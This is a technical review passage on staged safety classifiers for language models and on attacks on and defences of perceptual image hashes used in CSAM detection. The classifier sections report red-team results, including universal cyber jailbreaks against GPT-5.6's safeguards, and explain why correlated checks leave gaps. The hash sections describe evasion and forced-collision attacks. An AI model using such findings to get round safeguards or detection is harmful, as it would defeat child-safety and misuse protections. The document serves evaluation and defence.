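Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The first used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, following *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The second used one classifier that read each answer together with its prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own. The third put a smaller classifier in front of a newer version of the second system's classifier, and the fourth replaced the smaller classifier with a probe. People then tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions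 about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
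| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Screening with the probe takes about one eighth as much compute as the third system. If checking all traffic with the larger classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the small classifier takes about one third of a unit. The third system sent roughly 10% of traffic to the second stage, for a total of about 0.43 units. The probe takes almost no compute and sent 5.5% of traffic onwards, for a total of about 0.055 units.

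The original design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) increased the compute needed to run the protected model by 23.7%. If the first system in the table needed about the same amount, the fourth would add less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast the fourth system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% increase reported for the original design. But that increase represents about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and their own version of the original design refused 0.073% of queries. The reduction in compute is therefore much more impressive than the reduction in refusals.

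These results support staging mainly as a way to save money. The third system had almost the same vulnerability rate as the single classifier, about 0.009 per thousand attempts, at less than a fifth of the cost. A newer classifier and other engineering changes accounted for much of that saving.

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds instead of one. For a probe score $s$, their system decides as follows:

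$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the larger model} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{block} & s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

When the probe referred about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together made fewer weighted errors than either alone. The researchers also report that a combination could beat Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

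A larger checker can help only with cases that reach it. If the first stage forwards a share $r_1$ of harmful requests and the second catches a share $r_2$ of those, the system catches $r_1 r_2$. If both shares are 95%, the system catches about 90%. A disguise that the first stage cannot recognise therefore defeats the system, however capable the second stage is. Using a probe as the first stage addresses this weakness if the disguise is detectable in the activations.

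OpenAI screens GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra in stages. Classifiers that read activations can pause an answer while a separate system checks whether it is harmful. A fast classifier also flags messages about biology or cybersecurity, which a reasoning model then examines. OpenAI reports that the complete system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cyber cases on a deliberately difficult test set.

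For cyber cases, the system caught 74.9% from prompts and 79.8% from answers. If the overall figure counts cases caught at either point, two checks with independent errors would have caught about 95%. The overall figure was only 80.6%, which suggests that the two checks mostly missed the same cases. Such overlap makes an additional layer much less useful.

In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted up to 16% of total computation to the safety reasoning stage, even though it used smaller classifiers to choose what to examine in areas such as biology.

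Claude Fable 5 also uses a probe followed by a classifier for cybersecurity, according to SC Media's report on the model's system card. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers reliably diverted those requests to Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that the system detects such requests when nobody is trying to hide them.

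### What outside testers found

Researchers can alter pictures and check their hashes automatically, so they can report a success rate for the pictures they try. In tests of guard models, people more often look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across most questions in a subject without being redesigned for each. A 100% success rate against a hash therefore can't be compared directly with one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts against a guard model.

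Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the fourth system in the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues. They found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. With so few discoveries, the apparent improvement over the oldest system is uncertain. If the two were equally hard to break, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about one time in seven. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. If they were all equally hard to break, chance would produce such a difference roughly one time in twenty. The tests also differed in the model being protected and, in some cases, in the questions and rewards.

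The choice of testers also matters. Nobody in the paid testing programme found a universal jailbreak that made the third system answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had made progress towards one in a brief test.

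UK AISI had more success against GPT-5.6. OpenAI had already used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks. Its best attack initially succeeded on 10% of cyber tasks, but on none after further changes to the safeguards. Four private organisations also tested the system for more than a month. UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block the specific methods, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

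Unlike ordinary attackers, UK AISI's testers could read the final checker's reasoning, knew the exact wording of its policy and saw the classifiers' verdicts immediately. Similar access made image hashes much easier to attack and probably helped here too, but OpenAI does not report a matching test in which the same people worked without it.

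## Tests of hashes designed to resist attack

Researchers have tried to make image hashes harder to attack by training new hashes or changing how services compare existing ones. Most of these defences make known attacks less successful. Their drawbacks include missed copies, false matches, extra computation and visible changes to pictures, and the researchers have measured some of these much better than others.

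### Training against the worst case

When an attack on a hash fails, a better attack may still succeed. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertPHash*, therefore trained hashes for which they could prove that no sufficiently small change to a picture would break a match. Each hash is a neural network that learns to imitate an existing hash, such as PhotoDNA or PDQ. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{evasion}} + \lambda L_{\text{collision}} + \mu L_{\text{func}}.$$

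The first term is an upper bound on how far any permitted change can move a picture's hash from its target value. The second penalises the network if permitted changes could bring the hashes of two different pictures within the match threshold. The third keeps the calculated bounds stable early in training, and its weight $\mu$ then falls to zero.

To calculate these limits, the software follows a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose a toy network doubles its input, replaces any negative result with zero and then triples the result. If an attacker can choose any input from −1 to 2, doubling gives −2 to 4, replacing negatives with zero gives 0 to 4, and tripling gives 0 to 12. No permitted input can push the output above 12, so the software doesn't need to test every input.

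In a large network, the calculated range is usually wider than the true one, so a missing certificate does not mean that an attack exists. Yang and colleagues also used adversarial training, which trains a network on examples of attacks. At the largest change they considered, they could certify none of the network's results on handwritten digits, but the attack they tried evaded it only 19.6% of the time.

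### What CertPHash's certificates cover

The paper's summary reports a 100% certified no-evasion rate and a 95% certified no-collision rate for changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255, but these figures come from different networks. The no-evasion rate is for a network that imitates PhotoDNA, tested on everyday photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. For the no-collision rate, the researchers used handwritten digits and a smaller network that imitates PDQ, because the method for proving collision resistance could not handle larger networks. The smaller network also had a no-evasion rate of 99.9%, so one network can achieve both, though the researchers showed this only for digits.

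The no-evasion certificate covers every change within the 8-step limit, including changes that no attacker has thought of. It does not cover larger changes, including most crops and rotations. Yang and colleagues tested larger changes with an attack that evaded an ordinarily trained network on 89% of photographs but the certified one on only 1%.

The no-collision result is harder to interpret, partly because it covers only pairs of pictures whose hashes do not already match. If a network gave nearly every picture the same hash, very few pairs would be left to fail the test, and the network would also be nearly impossible to evade. The researchers also searched for inputs that match a given digit only among those within 96 brightness steps of it at every pixel. A picture that an attacker alters to match a digit it does not resemble would usually fall outside that range.

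The attacks the researchers ran are better evidence about forced collisions. One attack produced matches for 90% of photographs with the ordinary network and 19% with the certified one. Adversarial training did almost as well, at 22%. In a separate test, the researchers tried to make 6,000 celebrity photographs match any of 6,000 explicit images. This failed for every photograph with changes of up to 8 steps, but succeeded for 21% of them with changes of up to 32 steps.

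CertPHash also handled ordinary edits well. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA, 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for NeuralHash. This score is the probability that a hash puts a randomly chosen copy closer to its original than a randomly chosen unrelated picture. It depends only on which pairs are closer, so a hash can score well even if the service's threshold would match unrelated pictures. The paper reports false match rates near zero, but these are for whichever threshold worked best in the test, not the thresholds used for the certificates.

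Training the photograph network took about six hours on one graphics processor, compared with just over one hour for the ordinary network. Once trained, it uses no more computation per picture than an uncertified network of the same size. But the certificate covers only comparisons between two hashes from the new network, not matches against an existing list of PhotoDNA hashes.

### Averaging many noisy comparisons

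In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose DualShield, a defence that works with an existing neural hash. It uses randomised smoothing, in which the service adds random noise to both the uploaded picture and the listed picture, compares their hashes, repeats this thousands of times and takes the majority result. DualShield also alters each listed picture slightly before its owner publishes it, to make later copies harder to push outside the match threshold.

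The majority vote provides a certificate. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the service has established that a noisy pair matches with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is more than one half. Then no change to the upload smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can reverse the majority. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of the change is its Euclidean length across all the pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\sigma$ is 0.10 and $p$ is 97.7%, for example, $R$ is 0.20.

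Sun and colleagues report an average radius of about 0.30 for all eight hashes they tested. They set the noise level $\sigma$ to 0.10 and used 5,000 comparisons to estimate $p$. The highest radius this test can give is 0.2993, because 5,000 matches out of 5,000 establish only that $p$ is at least 99.86% at the paper's confidence level of 99.9%. Seven hashes averaged exactly 0.2993, and NeuralHash averaged 0.2987. The radius therefore mostly reflects the chosen noise and number of comparisons, and is little help in judging which hash is strongest.

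The certified radius is also very small. The test pictures had 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, so a radius of 0.30 allows an average change of less than a tenth of a brightness step per value. Brightening the whole picture by one step is a change of more than 11 times the radius. The smallest attacks in the study were over 130 times the radius, so the certificate does not guarantee that they fail, and the evidence that they do is experimental.

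The next table shows results with and without DualShield. The attack columns show averages across three attack sizes, and the column for ordinary edits covers only the mildest version of each edit.

| Hash | White-box evasion | Black-box evasion | Copies missed after ordinary edits | Unrelated pairs matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 100% → 20.6% | 35.2% → 4.4% | 0% → 7.7% | 0% → 0% |
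| DINOHash | 100% → 14.0% | 15.6% → 0% | 0.5% → 2.8% | 0% → 0% |
| HybridHash | 100% → 1.0% | 22.0% → 0% | 0% → 0.5% | 0.1% → 0.3% |
| SSCD | 100% → 3.3% | 73.1% → 5.9% | 0.5% → 23.6% | 0% → 0% |
| SimDINO | 100% → 43.7% | 16.6% → 0% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 0% → 0% |
| ViT2Hash | 100% → 12.0% | 2.3% → 0% | 0.1% → 3.9% | 0.1% → 0% |
| CertPHash imitating PhotoDNA | 94.2% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0.8% → 0.3% | 5.9% → 5.7% |
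| CertPHash imitating PDQ | 94.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Average | 98.6% → 11.8% | 20.6% → 1.3% | 0.3% → 6.0% | |

The average of 11.8% includes the last CertPHash version, which matched every pair of unrelated pictures and so gave no useful protection. Without it, the average would be 13.5%.

DualShield protects much less well against larger attacks. White-box attacks succeeded in 0.1%, 4.6% and 30.8% of attempts at the three sizes tested, which typically changed each value by about 12, 26 and 52 brightness steps. The middle size is close to Madden and colleagues' limit of 0.10 per pixel. At the largest size, attacks evaded SimDINO 98% of the time and NeuralHash 60% of the time, but they badly damaged the pictures. Sun and colleagues say the white-box attacker knew the defence, but they do not make clear whether the attack accounted for the added noise. If it did not,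 an attack that did might succeed more often.

### The costs of DualShield

SSCD is built to detect edited copies of images, but DualShield raised its overall miss rate from 0.5% to 23.6%. Most of the misses came from crops and rotations. SSCD missed 69% of copies after a two-degree rotation and 79% after a crop that kept 90% of each side, which people often make without trying to evade detection.

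Sun and colleagues' measurements suggest that the changes to published pictures are perceptible for several hashes, although their paper describes them as imperceptible. With DINOHash, the altered pictures had an average structural similarity of 0.70 to the originals, and the researchers saw differences in texture. This defence altered pictures more than Struppek and colleagues' attack did when it forced NeuralHash collisions, where the average similarity was 0.96. The two CertPHash versions needed smaller changes than DINOHash, with similarities of 0.92 and 0.99. A publisher could weaken the adjustment to preserve a picture's appearance, but would lose some protection.

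Making and certifying each decision takes 5,100 noisy comparisons. Checking one upload against a list of five million pictures this way would take 25.5 billion comparisons, so a service would need a faster search to pick out likely matches first. Sun and colleagues name the amount of computation as a problem for future work.

The noise is also a problem for CSAM lists, because DualShield adds it to the listed picture itself and a company usually has only the picture's hash. Someone allowed to hold the original could prepare hashes of thousands of noisy copies, but the study did not test this.

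### Pictures the defender did not publish

Adjusting a picture before publication works only if attackers start from the adjusted version. Photographers can arrange this for new pictures, and companies can do so for images their AI models generate, because they control the first copy anyone else receives.

The maintainer of a CSAM list cannot adjust an image before it circulates, because offenders already have the original by the time an analyst finds it. Altering the analyst's copy does not change theirs. The same is true of intimate images already shared and of pictures from another company's image generator. Even a photographer loses the benefit of adjusting an image if an unadjusted copy leaks.

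Only the other half of DualShield, the noisy comparisons, can be used for such material, including CSAM. The results for this half alone are much less encouraging than the headline results. White-box attacks succeeded in 43.8% of attempts and black-box attacks in 18.0%, only slightly below the black-box rate of 20.6% without any defence. When the two CertPHash versions are excluded, the success rates are 58% for white-box attacks and 24% for black-box attacks. For NeuralHash, white-box success ranged from 44% at the smallest attack size to 94% at the largest.

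### Why one CertPHash version matched everything

Sun and colleagues found that the CertPHash version imitating PDQ matched 100% of unrelated pairs and the version imitating PhotoDNA matched 5.9%, even without DualShield. These results seem to contradict the near-zero false match rates in the CertPHash paper, but the two teams used different configurations.

| | CertPHash paper | DualShield paper |
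|---|---|---|
| Picture size | 64 by 64 for photographs, 28 by 28 for digits | 512 by 512 |
| Threshold, PDQ version | 90 of 256 bits (35%) | 20% of bits |
| Threshold, PhotoDNA version | total difference of 1,800 across 144 numbers | 20% of bits |
| Test pictures, PDQ version | handwritten digits | ImageNet photographs |

Yang and colleagues trained their PDQ version only on digits. Sun and colleagues do not state what theirs was trained on. If it was also trained only on digits, its failure on photographs would be unsurprising and would not contradict the original results.

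The threshold does not explain the 100% rate, because a limit of 20% of the bits is stricter than the original 35%. If the network's output was otherwise the same, the original threshold would also have matched every pair.

*RD-PHash*, by Jiang, Sun and colleagues, points to a problem in the network's output. They hashed 1,000 photographs and measured the entropy of each bit, which is 1 if the bit splits the photographs evenly and 0 if it never changes. PDQ's bits averaged 1.00. Those of the CertPHash version that imitates PDQ averaged 0.43 after training against changes of up to 8 steps, and 0.50 after training against smaller changes.

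If the bits of a 256-bit hash have an average entropy of $E$, two randomly chosen pictures differ on average in at most $128E$ bits. This limit is 128 bits for PDQ and 55 for a network with an entropy of 0.43. With that network, unrelated photographs would differ on average by well under the original threshold of 90. The two studies share several authors and may have used the same network, so they do not confirm each other independently.

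The 5.9% rate for the PhotoDNA version is less conclusive because a share of differing bits cannot be converted into a total difference across 144 numbers. The rate at the original threshold could be higher or lower, but it would have to be far lower for the hash to be useful. At 5.9% per comparison, a list of 100 pictures would match more than 99% of unrelated uploads if the comparisons were independent.

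None of this disproves the no-evasion certificates. But a network that matches nearly everything is easy to certify against evasion, so the certificates mean little unless the same network also has a low false match rate at the same threshold and on the same kind of picture. Yang and colleagues do not report that rate for ordinary photographs.

The 0% rates for other hashes in the DualShield study should also be treated with caution, because Sun and colleagues tested 2,000 pairs drawn from only 100 pictures. Even if the pairs were independent, finding no matches would rule out only rates above about 1 in 670. A service with millions of listed hashes needs a rate many thousands of times lower than that.

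### Evening out the bits of PDQ and pHash

Jiang and colleagues designed their own defence, RD-PHash, for pHash and PDQ. Both hashes set each bit by comparing the strength of one wave in the picture with a middle value. A few waves are strong, but most are so close to the middle value that a small change to the picture can flip their bits.

RD-PHash mixes the strengths before turning them into bits. It multiplies the list of strengths $z$ by a fixed matrix $R$, chosen at random from those that preserve lengths:

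$$\tilde z = Rz, \qquad R^\top R = I.$$

Suppose there are only two strengths, 10 and 1, and the middle value is 0. A change of 1 can flip the second bit. One possible $R$ replaces the two numbers with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt 2$, which gives about 7.8 and 6.4. Flipping either bit now takes a change of at least about 6.4.

In tests on 400 photographs and AI-generated pictures, attacks of the same size flipped up to 71% fewer bits with mixing than with the other hashes tested. The mixed version of PDQ also kept an entropy of 1.00 and recognised cropped and rotated copies better than PDQ itself. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and no training, but a service would need a new list of hashes, as it would with any new hash.

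The study reports the share of bits flipped, not how often an attack evades a match at a given threshold, and did not test forced collisions. Attackers who knew $R$ still flipped many bits. The mixing step preserves distances, so the limits that Jain and colleagues proved for the hash before rounding still apply, and RD-PHash can only make the rounding step harder to exploit.

### Adversarial training in DINOHash

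DINOHash is meant to recognise AI-generated pictures after people edit and share them. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues built it from the DINOv2 image network (*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, 2025). They reduce the network's 768 output numbers to 96, record whether each is positive or negative, and use adversarial training to make the hash harder to manipulate.

DINOHash's developers tested it on a million pictures, which they cropped, compressed and partly covered with text. On average, 12% more bits stayed unchanged than with the best earlier methods. However, they calculated the false match rate rather than measuring it, assuming that each of the 96 bits behaves like a separate coin flip. This assumption can be badly wrong: Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that NeuralHash's 96 bits behaved like only 31 independent bits on celebrity faces. DINOHash removes correlations between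 its numbers across its training pictures, which should help, but a narrower collection such as portraits may still have correlations.

Singhi and colleagues say that adversarial training makes attacks extremely difficult, even for someone with full access to the network. In the DualShield study, however, every white-box attack on the undefended DINOHash succeeded. Even the smallest of these attacks typically changed each value by about 12 steps, more than the 8 that Singhi and colleagues treat as the usual limit for an imperceptible change, so the training may still protect against smaller changes. Black-box attacks succeeded in 15.6% of attempts, less than half the rate for NeuralHash.

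Their system also encrypts the registered hashes, which they say makes forced collisions impossible. Encryption stops an attacker from reading the list, but anyone with the public hash function and a registered picture can compute that picture's hash without the list.

### Random changes to the hash

Madden and colleagues proposed flipping a random share of a hash's bits each time the software computes it. A black-box attacker makes a tiny change to a picture, observes the new hash and uses it to choose the next change. To estimate the effect of each change, the attacker divides the difference between the hashes by the size of the change. Dividing by 0.001, for example, multiplies any random variation in the hash by 1,000.

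Flipping 10% of the bits as a defence cut the highest evasion rate against PhotoDNA from 92% to 27% when the attacker had to change 30% of the bits. When changing 20% was enough, 99% of attacks still succeeded. The defence worked better for NeuralHash and PDQ. When the attacker had to change only 10% of the bits, success fell from 99% to 21% for NeuralHash and from 64% to 0% for PDQ.

The researchers did not measure how many ordinary copies a service would miss because of the random flips. Flipping a tenth of PDQ's 256 bits moves a hash by about 26 bits, and Facebook describes a distance of up to 30 as a confident match. A copy that already differed from its original by 20 bits would differ by about 42 on average after the flips. A service could raise its threshold to catch such copies, but would then get more false matches.

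The defence also works only if the attacker has to use the randomised version, because someone with an ordinary copy of the software can plan an attack without any added noise.

### Longer hashes reveal more of the picture

A longer hash can record more detail, so the hashes of unrelated pictures can differ more. But a hash of $n$ bits can also reveal up to $n$ bits of information about the original. This matters most when people share hashes instead of pictures to protect their privacy, as they do with StopNCII.

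Microsoft said nobody could use PhotoDNA hashes to recreate the original pictures. In a 2021 blog post, Anish Athalye challenged this claim with a neural network he had trained to turn PhotoDNA hashes back into rough portraits. Madden and colleagues repeated the experiment with three hashes and several kinds of picture. The table gives the average structural similarity between the reconstructions and the originals.

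| Hash | Length | Celebrity faces | Varied photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 bits | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| PDQ | 256 bits | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| NeuralHash | 96 bits | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The longer the hash, the closer the reconstruction. Length may not be the only reason, because the three hashes also record different features.

Madden and colleagues argue that the privacy risk is small. Their network produced nothing meaningful from the varied photographs, and they could not recognise individuals in the reconstructed faces. They suggest that the faces looked plausible mainly because the network had learned what a typical portrait looks like. However, they measured only how similar the pictures were and did not test whether face-recognition software could identify the person. A better network might also recover more.

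A hash can also reveal what a picture shows even if no one can reconstruct the picture from it. According to Madden and colleagues, Struppek and colleagues found that NeuralHash hashes revealed information such as the type of object in the picture, even though they are the shortest of the three. A 2019 study by Nadeem, Franqueira and Zhai found that PhotoDNA hashes resisted this kind of classification, so length alone does not determine how much a hash reveals.

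Random bit flips can reduce the leakage. Flipping 20% of PhotoDNA's bits lowered the similarity for varied photographs from 0.41 to 0.26, while flipping 10% made no measurable difference. Madden and colleagues also recommend shorter hashes for privacy, but these reduce the distance between the hashes of unrelated pictures.

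## Checks placed around the hash

None of the hardened hashes stopped every attack, and some missed more ordinary copies than they did before hardening. A service can also accept that its hash will make errors and limit the harm they cause. Apple's 2021 design included several checks of this kind, but Apple never launched it, so some of them are supported only by argument.

| Check | Evasion | Forced collisions | Natural collisions | Unlisted material | Main costs | Evidence |
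|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several matches required | makes it easier | little help | strong help if errors are independent | no help | ignores small collections | calculated |
| Second, secret hash | makes it slightly easier | helps | helps | no help | a second hash list | argued |
| Human review | no help | helps | helps | only if something else flags it | staff see private and traumatic images | partly measured |
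| Appeals | no help | help after the harm | help after the harm | help wrongly flagged users | staff time | partly measured |
| Query limits | help if the attacker has no copy of the hash | same | no help | no help | tracking of users | laboratory tests only |
| List audits | no help | help against some planted entries | no help | no help | access to sensitive lists | argued |
| Classifier | may help | no help | no help | helps | more images to review | measured by its developer and partners |

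### Requiring several matches

Suppose an account holds $N$ photographs and each has a chance $p$ of wrongly matching the list. If the errors are independent and $Np$ is much smaller than 1, the chance of at least $k$ wrong matches is about

$$\frac{(Np)^k}{k!}.$$

For an account with 20,000 photographs, Apple's cautious assumption of one error per million images gives $Np = 0.02$. The table shows how quickly the risk falls as the service requires more matches.

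| Matches required | Chance of wrongly flagging the account | Accounts wrongly flagged per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50 | 20 million |
| 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 750,000 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 1 in 150 million | 7 |
| 6 | 1 in 11 trillion | fewer than 0.001 |

Six matches would meet Apple's target of one in a trillion for this account. Apple expected to require 30 because it assumed every photo library was larger than the largest real one. At one error per million images, requiring 30 matches meets the target for libraries of up to roughly 5.8 million photos.

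That margin also protects people whose photographs cause more errors than average. For someone with 20,000 photographs, the chance of 30 independent errors would stay below one in a trillion until the error rate passed about 1 in 3,500, nearly 300 times what Apple assumed. The margin would run out only in extreme cases. The account would have about 60 wrong matches at the rate of 1 in 330 calculated earlier for celebrity portraits and a list of five million entries, but that rate assumes every listed image is also a celebrity portrait.

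Errors that occur together are a bigger problem. Suppose the same person takes photographs in bursts of 30 nearly identical frames, and whenever one frame wrongly matches, the other 29 do too. The average error rate is still one per million, but the account contains only about 667 independent bursts. The chance of 30 wrong matches is about 667 in a million, or 1 in 1,500. The formula for independent errors gives less than one in $10^{83}$. Real bursts would rarely match so uniformly, and a service could reduce the risk by counting only matches to different entries on its list.

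The formula covers only accidental matches, so it does not apply when someone sends a user 30 doctored pictures. Requiring 30 matches makes this attack more work but gives no numerical guarantee against it. Under Apple's design, the victim would also have had to upload the pictures to iCloud Photos.

A match requirement also lets some offenders through. An account with 29 matches would have faced no action, and Apple could not have counted the matches, because phones would have replaced some of the encrypted vouchers with dummies. If NeuralHash missed 66% of copies, as it did in the celebrity test, an account would need about 90 listed images to produce 30 matches on average. Even an evasion method that often fails could keep a large collection below 30 matches.

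### A second hash on the server

Apple planned a further check for accounts that passed the limit. Its servers would compute a second, independent perceptual hash of the low-resolution copies and compare it with the known CSAM. Apple intended this to reject pictures altered to match under NeuralHash. It did not name the second hash. Educated Guesswork describes the step as a way to reduce the number of false matches people would have to review.

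Attacks on image hashes offer some indirect support for adding a second hash. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer found that forced collisions almost never carried over between hand-built and neural hashes, so a hand-built second hash would probably reject most pictures altered to force a match with NeuralHash alone. An attacker who knew both hashes could try to match both at once, so the second one has to stay secret. Keeping it on a server and hiding from the sender whether a picture passed both help, but PhotoDNA's software leaked even though Microsoft kept it secret.

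The second hash should also remove some natural collisions. It will remove fewer if both hashes produce the same false matches, which is likely for photographs that look alike.

Requiring both hashes to match makes evasion slightly easier, because a copy escapes if either one misses it. If each hash matches 90% of copies, both will match between 80% and 90%. A service could instead accept a match on either hash, which would make evasion harder but produce more false matches. In both cases, only an organisation that holds the original images can make the second list.

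### Human review and appeals

Apple did not have the listed originals, so its reviewers would have judged only whether a picture showed CSAM, not whether it was the same as the listed original. This would protect users even if the list included the hash of an innocent picture, such as a political poster, because a reviewer should reject the match however the hash got there.

The matches that Google's reviewers rejected are direct evidence that review catches some errors, but they do not show how many it misses. Apple's reviewers could have made the same kind of mistake as the reviewer who misjudged the San Francisco father's photographs, and they would have seen only low-resolution copies.

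A reviewer can also confirm a match correctly and still put an innocent person under suspicion. In 2024, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. Others had hijacked their social media accounts and used them to post abuse material, which automated systems then detected. The researcher Vera Wilde describes these cases in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Internet Policy Review, September 2026). The pictures were real abuse material, so a second hash or a stricter match requirement might not have helped, and somebody still had to find out who had posted them.

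That work takes time. The unit has 13 prosecutors for these cases and completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025, more than 1,100 per prosecutor. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues warn in *Investigating the Risks of Client-Side Scanning for the Use Case NeuralHash* that an attacker could deliberately overwhelm a service's reviewers with false alarms by spreading doctored pictures across many devices. A second hash that rejected most of those pictures before anyone saw them would save a lot of work.

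Review also reduces privacy, since a false match exposes someone's personal photographs to a stranger. When matches are correct, reviewers see images of abuse, often in large numbers. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, advises companies to train and support reviewers and to use tools that limit how much of the material they see.

Appeals give wrongly accused users a way to correct errors that reviewers miss. Scheffler and Mayer treat the ability to contest a decision as part of the transparency that a moderation system owes its users. Published figures show that some appeals succeed, but by then the company has closed the account and may have reported its owner. An appeal also works only if the company is willing to reverse its decision, which Google did not do in the father's case.

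### Limits on repeated queries

A black-box attacker learns by submitting many versions of a picture, so a service can slow the attack by restricting uploads. OpenAI's guide recommends rate limits, account controls and monitoring for products at higher risk of abuse. It also advises developers to link each upload to a stable user identifier. This advice is meant to make repeated misuse harder in general, and the guide gives no measurements of how well it works against attacks on hashes.

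The closest evidence comes from experiments by Madden and colleagues. When they limited the number of queries and the visible change to an image, every attempt to force a collision failed, but most attempts to evade PhotoDNA still succeeded. Their attacker could see exact hashes, so an attacker should learn less from the same number of uploads to a real service.

Query limits do nothing against an attacker who can test pictures offline, which anyone with a copy of NeuralHash, PhotoDNA or PDQ can do. The limits therefore mainly protect parts of the system that attackers have no copy of, such as a secret second hash or a private classifier. To enforce the limits, the service has to identify users, which also lets it track more of what each user does.

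### Auditing what enters the list

Scheffler and Mayer call the secrecy of a service's hash list "server privacy". This secrecy protects investigations and makes evasion harder, but it also prevents users from verifying that the service searches their photographs only for what it claims to.

Besides requiring two organisations to have supplied each hash, Apple planned to ship the same encrypted list of hashes to every user as part of the operating system. It would also publish a root hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the entire list, which users could compare with the one on their own phones. A changed list would have a different root hash, so Apple could not secretly give one person a special version.

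Independent auditors could then check that the list contained exactly the hashes the organisations had in common. Each organisation would vouch for the list it had supplied without handing over the images or the raw hashes. In a secure room on its campus, Apple would prove to the auditors that it had combined the lists correctly.

Such an audit verifies how Apple assembled the list, but not that every hash came from an image of abuse, because the auditor never sees the images. A bad entry would pass the audit if two organisations made the same mistake or two governments cooperated to add it.

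An audit also would not detect an attack that leaves the hash list unchanged. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe a government that alters pictures expressing support for LGBTQ+ rights or criticising the state so that they match hashes already on the list. It then spreads the pictures on social media and watches whose devices produce matches. Under Apple's design, the government would also have needed 30 matches per account, access to the results and the cooperation of Apple's reviewers. Apple said it would refuse any request to report material other than CSAM, but that promise is harder to audit than a list.

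Using only entries that two organisations share also reduces detection, because it excludes known images that only one of them has listed. Apple did not say how many entries this would remove.

### A classifier for images on no list

None of these checks helps with an image that nobody has listed. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image is CSAM. A model card describes how a model was built and how well it works. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this is the first model card for a CSAM classifier. ROOST develops free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the launch.

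OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier with help from NCMEC, which let it use restricted data from past cases. The classifier also gives a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. OpenAI offers it free to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate, from a test on user-uploaded images, that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first estimate, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags raises precision, the share of flagged images that show abuse, by a factor of 1.9. Neither figure gives the precision itself, which could, for example,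 have risen from 10% to about 20%.

Early partners reported results from their own services:

- At fal, which hosts AI image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM.
- At invideo AI, a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

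The first figure is a precision and the last is a recall. The middle one is neither, because a company may have reasons not to ban someone over a correct flag. The confidence levels and the mix of images also differed, so the three numbers cannot be ranked against each other.

According to ROOST, OpenAI's card explains why precision in an offline test can differ greatly from precision on live traffic. The main reason is probably that abuse is much rarer in live traffic. If a classifier detects 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, 99.9% of its flags are correct when half of the images are abusive, but fewer than 1% are correct when only one image in 100,000 is abusive.

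The card also reports how detection varies between groups of children. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier's main signal detected 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed abuse of Black children two and a half to four times as often as abuse of children in the other groups. Other developers do not publish comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better. In the card, OpenAI also acknowledges weaker results for the youngest children and says it has not tested the classifier on video.

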